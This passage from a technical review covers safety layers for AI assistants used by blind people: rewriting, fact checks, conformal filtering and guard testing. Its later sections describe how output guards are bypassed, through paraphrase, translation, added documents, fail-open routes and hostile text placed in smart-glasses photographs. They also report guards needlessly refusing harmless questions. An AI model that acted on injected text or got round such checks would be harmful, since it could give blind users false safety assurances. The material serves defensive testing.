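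Participants preferred Audo-Sight's guidance in 62% of responses and GPT-5's in 15%, and rated them equal in 23%. Those percentages fit 13 responses, split eight, two and three, so a couple of different answers would change them a lot. Speed was a major reason for preferring Audo-Sight. Both systems scored 4.1 out of 5 for helping people imagine the surroundings, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher for clarity, at 4.3 to Audo-Sight's 4.1.

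In the discussion afterwards, participants said they would rather have a fast system that corrects itself than a slow one that is more accurate at first. They also liked being able to trigger the fast route by using urgent language. Developers shouldn't dismiss this evidence of what blind people want from an assistant, but nobody in the trial was walking. A wrong "left" delayed participants only for a moment at a keyboard, and people might feel differently after following one through a crowded terminal.

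Participants differed on how the response editor should handle phrases such as "I see your point" and "Look under your chair", and on when the system should describe colours and other visual details. Bradshaw and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, but the disagreement is another argument for letting each user choose.

Other feedback was about directions. "Follow signs" is useless to someone who can't see the signs, and "walk straight" isn't enough guidance for a long corridor, where a small drift grows with every step. Participants suggested continuous updates on long walks. An editor could catch "follow signs", but continuous updates require new photographs.

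### What an urgent answer should keep

A system can reasonably skip the rewriter in an emergency, but it should still check the output, because urgent questions are the most likely to involve traffic, stairs or hot liquid. Most of the delay comes from generating new text. Matching the output against patterns for phrases like "safe to cross" takes almost no time, and a sentence detector as fast as SentGuard would add 36 milliseconds.

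An urgent route could therefore keep the detector and replace the rewriter with a few recorded sentences. If the local model generates "The road is clear, go now," the detector blocks the sentence and the app immediately plays "I can't tell whether it is safe to cross," without having to write a new sentence or synthesise speech. No study has tested this arrangement with disabled users, and a detector trained on ordinary chat would first need training on examples of such hazards.

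Audo-Sight chooses a route by judging urgency from the question, so a calm "Is anything coming?" may take the slow route, while "Quick, how many of these can I take?" may take the fast one. Bradshaw and colleagues plan to improve the detection of questions that are urgent but don't sound it. A question about a dose should always get the full check, however hurried the user sounds.

### Training a small model instead

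If the base model gave suitable answers in the first place, there would be less to rewrite. *Small yet Assistive* takes this approach with Smol-VL-BLV, a model of 500 million parameters that runs on a phone without a network. A much larger model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote descriptions of 9,646 videos in the style of professional audio description, and the small model learned from them. A second round of training then rewarded features that its makers considered useful:

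- up to 0.24 points for words such as "left" and "ahead";
- 0.20 for giving a distance that matches the larger model's;
- 0.40 for including "caution" when the larger model did;
- 0.16 for keeping to between two and four sentences.

After a final round on 50 selected descriptions, the share of answers giving a direction had risen from 29% to 100%, and the share giving a distance from 45% to 100%. A text-only rewriter can't supply these details, and the improvement doesn't require a separate editing step.

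The distances may be wrong, though. The larger model estimated them visually, and the researchers leave checking their accuracy to future work. In the four sample scenes, the model places most objects about one metre away, so it seems to be defaulting to that figure. A language model rated the descriptions' accuracy 2.4 out of 10, up from 1.1 before training.

The training also deducted 0.20 points for hedging phrases such as "appears to be" and "I cannot", which the researchers classed as signs of hallucination. This discourages the model from admitting what it can't see, and a text-only layer can't restore the uncertainty the model left out.

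The model is also not fast yet. On a Samsung Galaxy A55, it took 25.1 seconds to produce its first token and 27.1 seconds to finish, because the software could use only the phone's main processor. The same model took 2.4 seconds on a Mac and 1.7 seconds on a cloud graphics chip. Removing a rewriter that takes about a second would barely shorten the wait on that phone.

Twenty sighted people rated demonstration videos of the system at 4.1 out of 5 on average. The accuracy of its warnings scored lowest, at 3.5. No blind people took part, and the researchers say the system is not reliable enough to be a blind person's only navigation aid.

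Training a model to follow rules about directions, length and order is still better than rewriting its output, because the listener doesn't have to wait for the rewrite. But training is a poor replacement for a check on dangerous claims. In a system like Audo-Sight, a developer could train a small model to give the quick local answer, reward it for saying "I can't tell" when the picture is unclear, and have a fast detector check each answer before the system speaks it.

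## Finding the errors that rewriting adds or leaves in place

A layer can follow every rule, start speaking on time and still give the user a wrong fact. The rewriter may change a correct answer, drop something the user needs, or make a wrong answer sound reliable. Comparing the draft with the final answer can reveal a changed or missing fact, but not a mistake that was already in the draft. Finding that mistake requires checking the photograph again.

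### From the label to the voice

Suppose a blind man photographs a bottle of liquid medicine. The label reads: "Take 5 ml twice a day. Do not take on an empty stomach. May cause drowsiness. If affected, do not drive." Each row of the table shows a separate mistake that could affect one part of the label.

| Part | Base model's draft | What he hears | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | "It looks like 15 ml." | "Take 15 millilitres." | The base model misread the label, and the rewriter removed the doubt. |
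| Unit | "Take 5 ml." | "Take five spoonfuls." | The rewriter changed a correct answer. |
| Negation | "Do not take on an empty stomach." | "Take on an empty stomach." | The rewriter changed a correct answer. |
| Warning | "May cause drowsiness. If affected, do not drive." | Nothing | The rewriter dropped something he needed. |

A rewriter following a plain-language rule against abbreviations might change "5 ml" to "five spoonfuls". A medicine spoon usually holds 5 ml, so a patient who followed the rewritten instruction would take five times the intended dose.

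Formatting code can add mistakes after the rewriter has finished. A rule that deletes stray full stops, for example, could turn a dose of 2.5 ml into 25 ml. The checks should therefore run on the exact text that goes to the speech synthesiser. Before release, a developer can also transcribe some of the audio to catch units that the voice misreads.

The wrong dose is the hardest mistake for him to catch once rewriting has removed "it looks like", because that phrase was his only reason to take another photo. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, blind and low-vision participants looked for unreliable claims in AI descriptions. When they had only one description, they flagged 24 claims, five of them because of hedged wording. One participant found a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was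 among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

According to *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), older rule-based systems for simplifying biomedical text mostly made grammatical errors, while neural systems mostly make factual errors in fluent text. The most fluent systems in that contest were generally also highly factual, but people who have learned to trust a mostly accurate system are less likely to question its occasional mistakes.

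### Harm that users reported

The best figures on harm come from the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey, which Hanuschock and Silverman analysed in August 2026. Of its 1,735 participants, 622 used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, and 290 of those were blind or low-vision. The survey included a question about whether the AI had made a mistake that hurt them.

| Users of AI descriptions | Number | Reported a harmful mistake |
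|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision | 290 | 61 (21%) |
| Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 (about 9%) |
| Not disabled | 164 | 15 (9%) |

Blind and low-vision users had many more chances to meet an error, because about half of them used the tools every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. They also seem to use the tools more for medical and financial information. The gap therefore does not show that blind people get worse descriptions. But the figures leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, and the survey did not separate the base model's errors from those added by later editing.

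One participant got directions to chew tablets for a medicine that was a cream, and decided to check such answers with a person in future. Another used AI to read inaccessible tax forms and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking with a person.

Caption errors showed a similar gap. Thirteen of 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users (24%) reported a harmful mistake, compared with 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%). One participant wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog."

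### What simplification changes and drops

Plain-language rewriting carries the most risk of these errors because it usually changes every sentence. In 2025, Thakur described a small experiment in *The Scholarly Kitchen*, a blog about academic publishing. Thakur wanted to make peer reviewers' comments on finance papers easier to understand for people with cognitive disabilities. Thakur had GPT-4 simplify ten comments with a general plain-language prompt and with one that mentioned cognitive accessibility, and ran each prompt twice.

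GPT-4 changed "endogeneity" to "hidden effects". Endogeneity covers problems such as family background influencing both education and income, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of education. A researcher who reads "hidden effects" might look only for missing data and leave the real flaw uncorrected. GPT-4 also changed "bounded rationality", which means deciding with limited time and information, to "limited thinking ability". The new phrase is wrong and could insult the readers the rewrite is supposed to help.

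Other rewrites dropped the point of a comment. In one case, a reviewer had recommended a method for finding out why markets react to central bank announcements, but the simplified version mentioned only how fast and how strongly they react. The results also varied between runs. One version kept the term "sensitivity analysis" without explaining it, and another replaced it with "double-checking your methods".

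Thakur judged the rewrites alone and reported no error count or tests with disabled readers. A commenter on the post fairly objected that simplification always loses detail, so a developer has to decide in advance which details a rewrite must keep. The prompt about cognitive accessibility did not specify these for GPT-4.

Medical researchers have counted errors more carefully, though in documents for patients in general rather than in assistive products. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Lay readers' ratings of their own understanding rose from 2.16 to 4.04 out of 5. The error rate was 7.2% across 13 studies. The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, based on only two studies.

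*Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* found that error rates varied by model, with potentially harmful errors in 10% of reports from Mixtral-8x22B, 8.3% from Llama-3-70b and none from GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but a company that runs a small open model to keep medical data private should still measure the model's error rate before assuming that simplification is safe.

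Rates were much higher for medicine instructions in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026). Brazilian health professionals made 66 assessments of instructions from each of three systems. They judged that the instructions would lead to incorrect use in 15 assessments for ChatGPT-4.0 (23%), 19 for Llama 3.1 8B (29%), and 19 for the same Llama model when it was given the official patient leaflets. These systems wrote new instructions instead of editing existing ones, and the professionals' scores sometimes varied widely, so the figures don't give an error rate for a rewriter. But they are a good reason not to let a rewriter fill in missing dose details.

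### Counting omissions separately

Dropped facts are easy to overlook because every remaining sentence may be true. *Assessing the ability of large language models* found ten errors in spine reports that GPT-4 simplified using the better prompt. Six were omissions, such as leaving out where the spinal canal had narrowed, and four were inaccuracies.

An omission can be just as dangerous. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctor had changed several medicines, including replacing atenolol with metoprolol. One model's discharge instructions left out every medicine. A model trained with more detailed instructions included metoprolol but not the need to stop atenolol, so a patient following that version might take both.

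Reducing omissions may introduce other errors. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts rated summaries that a model had simplified either all at once or one segment at a time. They judged the summary complete in 92% of ratings when the model worked by segment, compared with 78% when it worked all at once, but they judged it correct in 80%, compared with 85%. With 60 ratings per method, neither difference is conclusive, but a single quality score would not have shown either one.

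Readers' opinions cannot replace these counts. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports two randomised experiments, each with 500 people, in which simplifying explanations of digital treatments increased how well people felt they understood them. The experiments did not establish whether people understood the explanations correctly, and a well-written explanation that contained a mistake could also raise their ratings.

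*Beyond Being Accurate* found a related problem when ten blind and low-vision people explored 3D models through spoken descriptions. The descriptions gave them a good general impression but often too little detail to specify a change to the model. Testing the descriptions only for accuracy would not have revealed this lack of detail.

### Comparing the rewrite with the draft

Plain code can compare numbers in a fraction of a second. It extracts every number from the draft and the rewrite, converts "five" and "5" to the same form, and reports any difference. The code has to keep each number with its unit and with what it counts, because "two tablets every six hours" and "six tablets every two hours" contain the same numbers, yet the second is nine times the dose.

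Code can also look for negations and limits, such as "not", "never", "unless" and "no more than". This check would catch the missing "do not" in the example, but it would also flag "Take it with food", a good plain-language version of "Do not take on an empty stomach". A missing "not" therefore calls for a check on meaning, while a changed dose should always stop the rewrite.

An entailment test provides one. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true, and small language models can learn to judge this. For a draft y and a rewrite z, the test has to run in both directions:

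- If y does not entail z, the rewrite contains something the draft does not support.
- If z does not entail y, the rewrite has lost something.

Leaving out the drowsiness warning passes the first test, because everything still in the answer is true according to the draft. Only the second test catches it. However, the second test also fails when the rewriter deletes a harmless phrase about the colour of the bottle. The layer can avoid this by listing the facts K that must survive, such as doses, negations and warnings, and accepting a rewrite only if

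y ⇒ z, and z ⇒ k for every k in K

where the arrow means "entails". The strict first condition would also reject a helpful definition that the rewriter has added, so the layer needs to treat entries from a checked glossary as part of y.

Small entailment models can do this kind of work well. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them to check claims about people against Wikipedia pages, and the small models matched or beat much larger language models that scored the same claims. The paper reports that they needed over 100 times less computation, though its own estimates for the smallest entailment model and gpt-oss-20b give a factor of about 29. Either reduction would help a layer that has to answer in speech.

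### Checking the photograph again

None of these comparisons can catch the "15 ml" error when it appears in both the draft and the rewrite. The layer needs to send that claim back to a component that can read the label.

The simplest method is to ask the base model again. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, split a description into individual claims and asked the same model whether each was true of the image. They scored each claim from 0 to 1, as PL-Guard does, by how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No".

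Scanned invoices were the closest material to a medicine label in their tests. The model LLaVA-1.5 gave its true claims about them an average score of 0.86 and its false claims 0.77, so its answers still leaned strongly towards "Yes" when it was wrong. A randomly chosen true claim would score higher than a randomly chosen false one about 73% of the time, which is better than guessing but far too unreliable for approving a dose. A separate text recogniser or a second photograph would give more independent evidence.

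Another method is to compare several models' descriptions. *Surfacing Variations* generated three descriptions of each image with each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then summarised where the nine agreed and disagreed. Fifteen blind and low-vision people had up to four minutes per image to find unreliable claims. They reported an average of 2.62 such claims with the summaries and 0.53 with a single description.

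Most of the extra reports were justified. Participants correctly identified 91 false or speculative claims with the summaries and 18 without them, while wrongly flagged claims rose from 5 to 13. One person distrusted a correct detail about Romania because only some models had mentioned it. The researchers chose difficult images and told people to look for problems, so users would probably notice less in daily life. Four minutes of comparison is also impractical for most spoken answers.

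A layer could compare different models' readings only for facts that could injure someone if misread. If two models read "5 ml" and one reads "15 ml", the layer should not take a vote. It could say, "I got two different readings of the dose. Please take another photo." Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistake.

| Check | Changed fact | Dropped fact | Polished mistake |
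|---|---|---|---|
| Code for numbers and negations | Finds many | Finds some | Cannot find it |
| Entailment in both directions | Finds many | Finds many | Cannot find it |
| Reading the image again | Finds some | Only if it looks for missing facts | Finds some |
| Comparing several models | Finds some | Finds some | Finds some, unless the models share the mistake |

The right response depends on which check fails. If the rewrite has changed or dropped a fact, the layer can deliver the original draft, provided the draft breaks no safety rule. If the photograph does not support a claim in the rewrite, the draft contains the same error, so the layer should withhold the draft too.

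### Deleting claims until the rest are true

All of these checks produce scores, so someone has to choose a passing score. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set that threshold statistically. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes the least certain claims from an answer until the remaining claims are all correct with a chosen probability.

The developer starts with a set of calibration examples, which are answers that people have already checked claim by claim. Suppose one of them contains these claims about the liquid medicine:

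| Claim | Confidence score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a cough medicine. | 0.95 | Yes |
| Do not take it on an empty stomach. | 0.80 | Yes |
| The dose is 15 ml. | 0.60 | No |
| Take it twice a day. | 0.50 | Yes |

If the filter deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold τ, the lowest safe threshold for this answer is 0.60. That removes the false dose, but also the true claim that scored lower. Every calibration example has its own lowest safe threshold, r.

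With 99 examples, the developer sorts the 99 values of r from smallest to largest. For an error limit α of 10%, the position of the right threshold in that list is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

so τ is the 90th smallest value. To see why, add the next user's answer to the list, making 100. If that answer comes from the same source as the others, its r is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It has a 90 in 100 chance of being in one of the first 90, and in those cases τ is high enough to remove every false claim. The argument makes no assumption about how good the scores are. Poor scores just force the filter to delete more.

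The same formula shows how much data a stricter limit requires. For a 1% limit, k is 99, so τ is the highest of the 99 values. For any stricter limit, k is 100, but the list has only 99 values, so the system can guarantee the limit only by deleting everything. A limit of one error in 1,000 answers requires at least 999 checked examples.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. For short biographies, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 30% to 80% while keeping around half of the claims. They calibrated on only 25 examples at a time, and the share of correct answers varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With 99 examples and a 10% limit on errors, standard theory gives a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

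### What the guarantee leaves out

An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. The filter also treats all claims alike, so it may keep the name of the medicine and delete "Do not take it on an empty stomach", leaving an answer that is true but lacks a warning the user needs. A layer for medicines should report a low-scoring dose or warning as unreadable instead of deleting it.

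Deleting one claim can also make another meaningless. For example, "If affected, do not drive" makes no sense without the sentence about drowsiness. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes uncertain claims less specific instead of deleting them. This works well for describing a scene, where "a bird" is still useful when "a sparrow" is uncertain, but not for giving a dose, where "a small amount of liquid" is too vague to be useful.

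After filtering, a language model usually joins the remaining claims into sentences. The guarantee for the final text assumes that this step doesn't add or remove anything. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to join the claims, and GPT-4 could make the same mistakes as any other rewriter. The merged answer therefore still needs the code-based and entailment checks.

The promise is also an average over all answers, so a product that gets nearly every cereal box right could meet a 10% limit while getting many medicine labels wrong. Medicine labels need their own calibration set and a stricter limit.

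Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, extended the method to image descriptions. Filtering cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an error from 87.8% to about 10%. But when Atabuzzaman and colleagues ran this filter for comparison, it deleted every claim in 57 of 100 test descriptions. If those blanks count as correct, an error rate of about 10% across all 100 would mean that about 10 of the 43 remaining descriptions contained an error, or nearly one in four.

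With their yes-or-no score, Atabuzzaman and colleagues reduced the number of blank descriptions to 25 of 100. About 9 of the other 75 (12%) contained an error. They offer a weaker guarantee, which limits the average share of false claims but doesn't ensure that every claim is true. They aimed for a limit of 10%, but correcting for the thousands of possible thresholds they tried raised the guaranteed limit to 17%. On invoices, the filter left 40% of one model's answers and 53% of another's completely blank.

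### Calibrating on the wrong photographs

For everyday scenes, both image studies calibrated on MSCOCO, a standard collection of web photographs, presumably almost all taken by sighted people. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for a blind user, because it requires the new photograph's r to be equally likely to fall anywhere in the list of 100. If blur makes the model confidently misread more labels, those answers need higher thresholds, and more than 10% of them will fall beyond the 90th position.

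*It's trained by non-disabled people* tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model correctly identified 98% of products in clear pictures, 75% in pictures with one quality problem, such as blur or bad framing, and 69% in pictures with several. The study also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, who said the error they encountered most often was the omission of critical information. Conformal factuality does not count omissions as errors.

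*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies conformal methods to a different problem, gives a limit on the damage. Let ρ measure how far the cases in use differ from the calibration cases, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The guarantee then falls from 1 − α to

1 − α − ρ

Suppose 40% of users' photographs are blurred or cut off in ways that never occur in the calibration set, while the rest match it. Then ρ is 0.4, and the developer can promise only that 50% of answers will be correct, rather than 90%. The actual share may be higher, especially if the model's scores fall when a picture is blurred.

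Chen and colleagues observed this kind of failure in text. When they calibrated the threshold on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when the answers contained plausible false claims. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set could bring the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. Changing the base model can therefore break the guarantee even if the users and their photographs stay the same. A company that rents its model has to recalibrate after every update.

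A filter could reject inputs that look unlike the calibration set. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses such a filter in a system that translates instructions into formal logic, and limits how often the filter rejects ordinary inputs. Like any method based on a finite sample, it can't catch every unusual input. In an assistive app calibrated on sighted people's pictures, such a filter would also reject many of the blurred and badly framed photographs that blind people take.

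The calibration photographs should therefore come from blind people using the product, with their permission. VizWiz pictures would be closer to these than MSCOCO pictures, but a model that saw them in training may do unusually well on them, so new ones are safer. The set also has to include illegible photographs. *It's trained by non-disabled people* cites an earlier analysis in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible. The correct output for the other 54% is a request for another photograph, and a developer who leaves those pictures out will set the threshold too low.

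## Testing the layer against bypass

A calibrated threshold cannot stop an answer that bypasses the check. Most bypasses in an assistive product will probably be accidents, because a blind person asking about a road has no reason to defeat the layer that protects them. Others are deliberate, and the user may be the victim of those.

Testing cannot show that a layer is perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can enforce a policy exactly only if some program could correctly sort every possible output into allowed and forbidden. A ban on a particular word meets that condition, but a ban on anything that would lead someone to step into traffic does not, because it depends on the output's meaning and effect. Using a language model as the guard does not remove this limit. But the proof sets no minimum error rate, so a guard can still be accurate enough to be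 useful.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks both the questions and the answers of Uber's customer-facing agents. On 2,000 test messages, it let through 4.7% of those it should have blocked and blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. The paper reports rates below 2% and 1%, respectively, in daily operation. Uber tested its own product, and the test labels come from the same list of permitted requests that the guard enforces, which probably makes the guard look more accurate than it is. Neither Uber's agents nor the systems in the other guardrail tests below are assistive products with a rewriting layer, so the rates suggest which weaknesses to look for, but not how often a blind user would encounter them.

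### When the wording changes

Paraphrases can fool guard models as well as word lists. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword answers without changing their meaning, then gave every version to six open guard models. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the answers it confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe had a rewording that the same guard rated unsafe.

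Those percentages are less reliable than they look. Two guards scored exactly 50% and 75%, which suggests that some groups contained only a few answers, and the small model that wrote and checked the rewordings may have changed some meanings. Still, the weakness matters for a rewriting layer because the layer itself rewords answers. This is another reason to run the detector on the final wording.

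The layer's fallback messages also need testing, because a guard can block them. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all versions of an answer a similar score. This cut the average share of answers whose label flipped between versions from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 27.9% to 9.1% for IBM's larger Granite Guardian.

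### Other languages and misheard questions

Microsoft trained and tested the text filters in its Azure cloud service on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. How much quality drops depends on the guard. In *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, the strongest guard had an F1 score of 0.84 on English answers and 0.83 on answers in five other languages. The weakest guard's score fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

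To isolate the effect of language, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, took 1,220 actions proposed by software agents, translated only the user's request, and had 19 guards judge the same actions again. Among the nine smallest guards, translation into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts beyond the guards' ordinary noise, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%. One small guard's detection rate for unsafe actions fell by 7.4 percentage points when the requests were in Amharic. Medium-sized guards tended to block more harmless actions instead, and the strongest commercial models barely changed. A product that runs a small guard on the phone for privacy is therefore more exposed than one that uses a large model in the cloud.

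Averages can also hide severe failures. A guard blocked 12% of the actions for one Paris hotel request, but 92% after the request was translated into Turkish.

Rewording the requests in English or adding typos had much less effect. This does not contradict Pinneri and Louizos, because they reworded the text that the guard was judging, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the request beside it. Rewording the answers should therefore have a larger effect on a layer that checks answers than rewording the requests would.

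Typing errors are also a poor substitute for speech-recognition errors, which usually replace one real word with another. Suppose a blind man at a kerb asks, "Is the road clear?" and the recogniser writes, "Is the code clear?" The base model replies, "Yes, it's clear." A detector that uses the question to tell whether the reply is about a road or printed text would let the reply through. To find such cases, a developer has to play recorded questions through the whole system, including recordings made beside traffic and by people with speech impairments.

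### Answers that skip the check

Some output never passes through the layer. Audo-Sight's urgent route skips the response editor, and the Azure filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A captioning product that relied on that filter would show Whisper's transcripts unchecked. Stored answers, notifications and error messages can also reach the user by separate routes.

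The earlier calculation of leaked answers covered only drafts that entered the loop. For a whole product, let sᵢ be the share of rule-breaking answers that take route i, and mᵢ the share of those that the layer misses. The overall miss rate is

M = Σ sᵢ mᵢ

If 80% of rule-breaking answers pass through a route with a 5% miss rate and 20% pass through a route with no check, the overall miss rate M is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%. Even a perfect detector on the main route would only reduce M to 20%, so finding the unchecked route matters far more in this example than improving the detector.

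A checked route can also become unchecked. If the Azure filter is down or too slow, the service delivers the answer unfiltered and adds an error message to the accompanying data. Engineers call this failing open. An app that does not look for the error will read the unfiltered answer aloud. If the filter were unavailable 2% of the time, a 5% miss rate would rise to 6.9%.

The alternative is to fail closed, delivering nothing that hasn't been checked. Uber's guard fails closed on inputs that are too long for it, about 2% of its traffic. For a blind user, failing closed on everything could mean losing the only description available. A sensible compromise while the filter is down is to let a description of a painting through after a simple pattern check, but replace any answer about a road or a dose of medicine with a recorded sentence.

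### Extra documents can change the verdict

A detector may also change its verdict because of harmless text beside the answer. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for documents and add them to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such documents change the verdicts of Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and collected answers from eight language models. Each guard then judged the same request or answer with and without the passages.

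| | Guard judges the request | Guard judges the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 6,795 | 54,179 |
| Verdicts that changed, on average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of a sample of 150 |

The passages did not make any answer safer or more dangerous, so a reliable guard would have given the same verdict both times. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. In a separate test, most verdict changes on harmless requests corrected false alarms. The encyclopedia text seems to push guards towards "safe", which helps with harmless requests but hides the danger in harmful ones.

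The remedies that She and colleagues tried were weak. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer cut the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the five guards to ignore the documents reduced changed verdicts on answers for all of them, but for four it raised the share of changes on requests that went from right to wrong.

This is awkward for assistive products, where a detector often needs extra evidence, such as a medicine leaflet or a caregiver's list. Unlike a Wikipedia passage, that evidence bears directly on whether the answer is safe. A developer could give the caregiver's list to code that compares doses, and give the general safety detector only the question and the answer. If one model has to do both jobs, the developer should test it with and without the documents.

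### Hostile text in the photograph

In most studies of deliberate bypass, the attacker is the person typing, but with smart glasses it may be someone who has left a written message where the camera will capture it. The base model treats the message as an instruction, and the wearer gets a false answer. A blind wearer is less likely than a sighted one to notice the message or realize that the answer is wrong.

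*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with photographs taken through AI glasses in more than 200 places. The highest attack success rates were 96% in simulation and 60% in real settings. The harms tested included wrong directions, false assurances about hazards, abusive language and refusals to describe the scene. Some of the attack messages were hard even for sighted people to notice.

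Li and colleagues tested the models without a rewriting layer, but the kinds of harm suggest where one would help. A rule against saying that a path is safe would remove that false assurance whatever caused it, and an abuse filter could catch the insults. A text-only layer would miss a wrong direction such as "The exit is on your left", because it reads like a correct one. The layer would probably also pass a forced refusal, which the user might blame on a blurred photograph.

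Li and colleagues built a defence that reads the text in the scene and covers suspicious parts before the base model receives the image. It reduced successful attacks on their photographs, but blind people often want the text read to them. A less drastic option is to read the message aloud as a quotation, beginning "A sign says", without acting on it. The detector and rewriter then need the same protection as the base model, because the quotation is part of their input and they may be language models too.

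Speech can cause similar confusion when a smart-home assistant mistakes television dialogue or an overheard conversation for a command. In *PromptShield Home*, a study of this problem by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), the best single layer of defence made the right decision in 76.5% of cases. Always choosing the right layer for each case would have raised that to 94.1%, but a real product would have to choose without knowing the answer. These percentages equal 13 and 16 out of 17, so the comparison may be based on few cases.

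Users can be attackers too, such as a stalker who wants an app to name a stranger. Pal and colleagues had several leading models attack Uber's guard over multiple turns. Even when the attackers had the full list of permitted requests, the guard blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable model, and at least 90% in all other conditions. However, the models refused to attack in 17% to 71% of first attempts, so a determined person might get past the guard more often.

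### Four designs for an output guard

Pal and colleagues also compared four ways of building the guard, for questions and for answers. They rated each design but did not publish separate error rates.

| Design | How it decides | Accuracy | Works for new agents | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Compares the text with stored examples | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Learns from labelled examples for each agent | Medium | Medium | Medium |
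| Hybrid | Uses similarity for clear cases and a language model for the rest | High | High | High |
| Language model | Reads a written policy and answers "allow" or "block" | High | High | Low |

Uber chose the language model because it needed the least upkeep for its accuracy, although similarity search was the fastest. The ratings reflect the needs of a company with many agents. A developer with one product and a fixed set of hazards might find a classifier easier to maintain than Uber did.

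Pal and colleagues found that the content of the policy affected error rates. A list of forbidden things caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of harmless messages outside the agent's job, and it missed 49.0% of everything it should have blocked. A list of permitted things, refined after one round of errors, missed 4.7%. Using both lists cut misses to 2.0% but raised false alarms from 3.6% to 8.2%.

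A list of permitted claims could work for particular hazards, although a list of permitted topics would be a bad fit for an app that describes whatever a blind person points a camera at. At a crossing, the policy might allow the app to name objects, give their positions and say that it cannot judge safety, and block everything else. This would stop "nothing is coming" even if nobody had anticipated that phrase.

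### OutGuard and needless refusals

OutGuard, the system in *Safe responses matter*, uses the base model's internal states to judge answers, to avoid the needless refusals that input filters cause. It trains one classifier for each stage of the model's processing and counts the votes of only those that perform well.

| Test | Base model | Unsafe answers missed | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
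| Data similar to the training data | LLaVA 1.6 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Unfamiliar data | LLaVA 1.6 | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Harmless questions that sound risky | LLaVA 1.6 | Not applicable | 58.4% |
| | Qwen 3.5 | Not applicable | 63.2% |

OutGuard improves on the other guards in the comparison, which refused between 71% and 100% of the harmless but risky-sounding questions, but it is still far too strict for an assistive product. A blind person who asks which bottle under the sink is the bleach is trying to stay safe, and a guard that refused most such questions would make the kitchen more dangerous. Refusals also rose on unfamiliar data, which is a concern for products that handle blind people's photographs.

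### A bypass test, step by step

No standard bypass test exists in these studies for assistive products, but their methods suggest a practical procedure.

1. **List every route to the user.** Make the base model return a planted sentence, such as "The road is clear, go now," on each route, and listen to what comes out. Then switch the detector off and repeat the test.
2. **Write cases in pairs.** Match each answer that breaks a rule with a similar one that does not, such as "The road is clear" and "I can't tell whether the road is clear."
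3. **Measure the noise.** Run every case again without meaningful changes. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed.
4. **Vary one thing at a time.** Change the wording, the language, the recording of the question, the added documents or the text in the photograph, and keep the rest the same.
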